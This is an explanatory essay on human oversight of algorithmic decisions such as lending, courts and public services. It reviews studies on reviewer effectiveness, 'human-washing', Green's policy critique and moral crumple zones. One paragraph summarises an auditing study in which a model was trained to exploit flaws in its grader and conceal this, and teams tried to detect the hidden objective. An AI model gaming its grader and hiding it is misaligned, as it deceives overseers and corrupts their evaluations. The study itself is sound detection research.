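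Output review and partial interpretability cover only some of each other's gaps. Internal tools can reveal that a model relies on a fragile reason before it causes a wrong decision, and statistics on outputs can reveal unfairness that isn't apparent from the labels given to the model's internal features. Neither can show the lender whether the people it refused would have repaid, because that depends on those people, not on the model. When a reviewer lacks the expertise to judge an answer, internal tools might show that the model's reasoning was dubious, but sensible-looking reasoning doesn't prove that the answer is right. Both methods also depend on a person noticing that something is odd, and a reviewer who isn't suspicious of low scores for the south may not be suspicious of a neuron that produces them.

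The closest thing to a direct test is an exercise that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the software that graded its answers, and to conceal this, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only run the model, did not. This result favours examining internals, but the training data also contained strong clues, and the exercise involved only one model.

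A better test would use many loan models, some sound and some built with known faults, such as a shortcut that is about to fail or a bias that affects only borderline applicants. Some teams would get the outputs and statistics, some the internal tools, and some both, and all would have the same number of hours. The sound models would show how often people using neuron labels report faults that don't exist.

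The researchers should measure the share of faults that both methods miss. If it is as high as the share that output review misses alone, the lender would be paying for the internal tools and gaining nothing. The test should include faults that arose naturally as well as seeded ones. The teams should then repair the faults they found, and the researchers should test the repaired models on applicants from a later year or another region, because a model will keep refusing the same people if a fault is explained but not fixed.

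## Does a human reviewer make people trust AI decisions?

A human reviewer can reassure the people a model judges even if the reviewer misses the model's hidden faults. Loan applicants rarely learn how many errors a lender's officers catch, so they must judge the process by the lender's description. Researchers have run experiments on how people respond when that description includes a human reviewer.

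Naomi Aoki ran one of the best-known experiments on this question, an online study of using AI to draw up nursing-care plans in Japan. Aoki found in 2021 that people initially trusted the AI more if they were told that humans were still involved in the decisions.

The largest recent study, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), looks at courts. In two experiments, 7,651 participants rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted the algorithm's recommendation but had the final say. Participants thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer closed this gap, even when the reviewer barely scrutinised the recommendation. An earlier version of the study, presented at a seminar at ACLE (2025), a research centre in Amsterdam, compared thorough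 and brief reviews and found that a brief one was enough to close the gap.

The participants knew how carefully the judge had reviewed the recommendation, but this made little difference to their trust. This suggests that public trust is a poor sign that human review works. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate.

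Adding a human reviewer closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Black liberals may have trusted human judges less to begin with, though that is a guess.

The thoroughness of human review did matter in *Fair governance with humans and machines*, an experiment by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach on predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Participants rated machine predictions with a lot of human involvement as the fairest and fully automated decisions as the least fair. Their beliefs about accuracy explained part of the difference, so some apparently assumed that a person and a machine together make fewer mistakes. That is often untrue when the machine is more accurate than the person.

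In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) told 223 people that a city was using AI to find illegal holiday rentals. In some versions, the AI's output alone triggered a warning letter to the owner. In others, a civil servant looked at the output and decided whether to send one. People rated the process with the civil servant about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. The civil servant's involvement explained roughly a third of the variation in how capable the decision-maker seemed, and somewhat less of the variation in its perceived integrity and benevolence. These effects are large, but average perceived benevolence rose only from −1.68 to −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, so the city still seemed somewhat uncaring even with a civil servant involved.

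### Where a reviewer adds little trust

Yurrita and colleagues cite two other experiments, one of them their own, in which perceived fairness did not differ significantly between full automation and a system with a human supervisor. The human supervised every decision in one experiment and only those the AI was unsure about in the other. Perhaps people value a human who makes the decisions more than one who only supervises, but the studies differed in other ways too.

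People also care about other things more than human review. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, showed 2,143 UK residents pairs of systems for processing visas or parking permits and asked which they preferred. The systems varied in features such as accuracy, cost and how much of each decision the algorithm made.

For visas, and for parking permits based on where people lived, a system was more popular when an official had 75% of the decision, but accuracy and cost mattered far more. For permits based on need and caring responsibilities, where officials had a lot of discretion, people preferred to limit the official's share to 25%. More human involvement also did little to make up for other flaws, such as an inaccurate algorithm.

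The experiment may understate the value of a human presence. Even the most automated version mentioned an administrator who processed the application, so every participant could picture an official. It's also unclear what it means to make 25% of a decision.

Horvath and colleagues told participants that the algorithm was right 80%, 90% or 99% of the time, but not how often the officials were right. None of the other experiments seems to have reported the reviewers' performance either. The experiments varied whether a person was involved, and sometimes how thoroughly, but not how well that person did the job.

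A simple experiment could fill this gap. Researchers could tell one group that a lender's officer cuts the number of wrong decisions from 500 to 375, and another group that the officer raises it from 500 to 1,230. If both groups trusted the lender equally, their trust would not depend on whether the review worked.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green thinks governments' faith in human reviewers is misplaced. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

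Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. Restrictions on solely automated decisions miss many of the most controversial systems, because a judge or social worker already makes the final decision. Human discretion can also make decisions worse. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London judged matches from a live facial-recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

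As for meaningful involvement, officials in most high-stakes settings can already override the system, and explanations can increase their trust in wrong answers. They also can't easily limit a score's influence on their decisions. In simulated court cases, seeing a risk score led people, including judges, to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. Measuring how often reviewers catch errors would not reveal this, because even a perfectly accurate score can distort the decision.

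Green's claim that the vast majority of research points this way needs some qualification. Staff in Allegheny County overrode many faulty scores, and ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports that loan evaluators did better than both the algorithm and unaided people when they overrode the algorithm mainly where it contradicted itself. But a law that only requires a reviewer applies to bad arrangements as well as good ones, so Green is right that legislators can't assume review will work.

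Green also argues that requiring oversight makes faulty systems seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors, bias and due process with COMPAS, the secret risk score, but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because judges have no reason to look at the score unless it can change a sentence, and if it can, the court still has to decide whether it is good enough.

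Agencies can promote an algorithm as accurate and still point to a human reviewer when people criticize it. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the result only a "second opinion" that a person would review.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe a similar mistake, the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into the trap when they notice that an algorithm can't do something and try to solve the problem by adding a human. But someone who is compassionate in conversation may not be compassionate when they have 300 files to clear, each with a score already attached.

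Green also argues that better reviewers can't fix a system that is wrong in principle. Someone who thinks police facial recognition is unjust surveillance won't be satisfied by officers who correct every false match, since their corrections would only make the surveillance more effective and harder to oppose. This objection won't persuade people who accept the surveillance, but it shows why accuracy can't settle every dispute about a system.

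### Making agencies prove that oversight works

Green doesn't want governments to abandon algorithms or to let them run unsupervised. Under Green's alternative, an agency would have to justify a system publicly before using it. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, the agency would consider how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much the decision depends on individual circumstances that no rule can anticipate:

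| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm's role limited to what research supports | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm's role limited to what research supports |

If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency must show by experiment that this improves decisions and that the reviewers can do what it expects of them. Green suggests testing the arrangement on members of the public first, because that is quick and cheap, and then on the officials who would use it. The agency would also need a plan to keep monitoring those officials afterwards. Finally, it would publish its case and seek approval from the public or an elected body. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the city council's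 approval to use surveillance technology.

Green's test of trustworthiness includes access to the source code, the training data and the development process. That access would address secrecy, but a neural network could pass the test and still be too complex for anyone to understand.

The proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, which chooses the system and can arrange the tests. However, it holds unaided officials to too low a standard. They are the default in three of the four boxes without having to pass an experiment first, though they may be less accurate or more biased than the algorithm. An agency should test officials with the system, officials without it, and the system alone, and judge all three by the same measures.

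Public approval also has a weakness, because if a brief review satisfied participants in the court experiments, it might satisfy city councillors too. The agency's report would need to include catch rates and false override rates as well as a description of the reviewers' powers.

### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer can also protect an AI system and the organisation behind it by taking the blame for a failure, despite having had little control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

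One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the valve was shut and made the accident worse. Much of the blame fell on them, though the control room's designers had given them a misleading light.

Green describes a more recent case in which Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who attributed the failure to "a horrible investigation". Yet the chief had also said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

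The chief was partly right. Even if only one match in 25 is right, a match can be a useful lead, provided that detectives look for independent evidence before they arrest anyone. But leaders who buy such a system should expect some detectives to trust it too much, and those leaders are responsible for the consequences.

Loan officers could be in an even worse position. No single officer could see that the model refused too many borderline applicants from the south of the city. But if a court later finds discrimination, every refusal in the lender's records will have an officer's name on it.

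An officer who signed those refusals without opening the files deserves some blame, unless managers allowed no time to read them, but one who read every file carefully could not have known that anything was wrong. Green would hold reviewers responsible only to the extent that the agency could reasonably have expected them to do the job. The UK financial regulator thinks senior managers should be personally responsible for AI systems, which also helps because it directs blame towards people who can change or withdraw the model.

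### What a reviewer can offer besides accuracy

A human reviewer may be worth having even if they don't make decisions more accurate. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* says people feel better when a human is involved because they expect that person to consider their circumstances, listen to objections, explain the decision and take responsibility for it. But the essay warns that people may trust a reviewer who can't do these things, such as a doctor who doesn't understand the AI's diagnosis any better than the patient does.

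A loan officer can hear an applicant out without understanding the model. Suppose an applicant explains that two late payments happened during a hospital stay. The officer can check the dates and believe the story. Deciding whether it should change the decision is harder, because the model may have refused the applicant for some other reason. If the officer can run the model again without the late payments, they can see whether the result changes. With only the score, they would have to guess, or ignore the score and decide from the file.

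A hearing has some benefit even without a human judge. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that offering a hearing and making decisions easier to interpret each narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges. But a hearing before either kind of judge is worth little if nothing the person says can affect the result.

Giving reasons has a similar effect. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), 4,250 people in Germany rated decisions about a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and a university application. Some were given no reasons, or only a statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations. Others were told how the criteria applied to the case, or what would have had to be different for another result. These specific reasons made both human and automated decisions seem fairer,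 but they helped automated decisions more, which narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between the two and sometimes closed it.

The researchers wrote the reasons into the scenarios, so participants had no cause to doubt that they were true. A false reason for a black-box system's decision might reassure people just as much as a true one.

An officer can honestly say "I refused you because your debts are half your income" if that reason would have been enough without the model's score. If the score changed the outcome, the full reason includes a number that the officer can't explain, and leaving it out would mislead the applicant about how the decision was made. So the officer can give complete reasons most easily when the model made no difference, which is the difficulty the Wisconsin court faced.

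Mercy depends least on understanding the model. An official who cancels a benefit debt because the claimant is dying needs to know about the illness and have permission to act on it, but doesn't need to know how the computer calculated the debt. Mercy can be unfair, as when judges are more lenient towards white defendants than Black defendants with the same score. And an agency that judges its staff by accuracy alone will discourage mercy, because it will count cancelling a correctly calculated debt as a mistake. The agency could have staff record merciful decisions separately, then check who benefits from them.

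A reviewer who can't see inside the model can answer for only part of the result. A loan officer, for example, can say whether they read the file, listened to the applicant and used their authority to change the decision. They can't say why the model gave its score or why the lender considered the model good enough to use. The applicant needs to get those answers from the manager who chose the model. The officer can help by passing on the applicant's complaint, as long as the manager has to reply.
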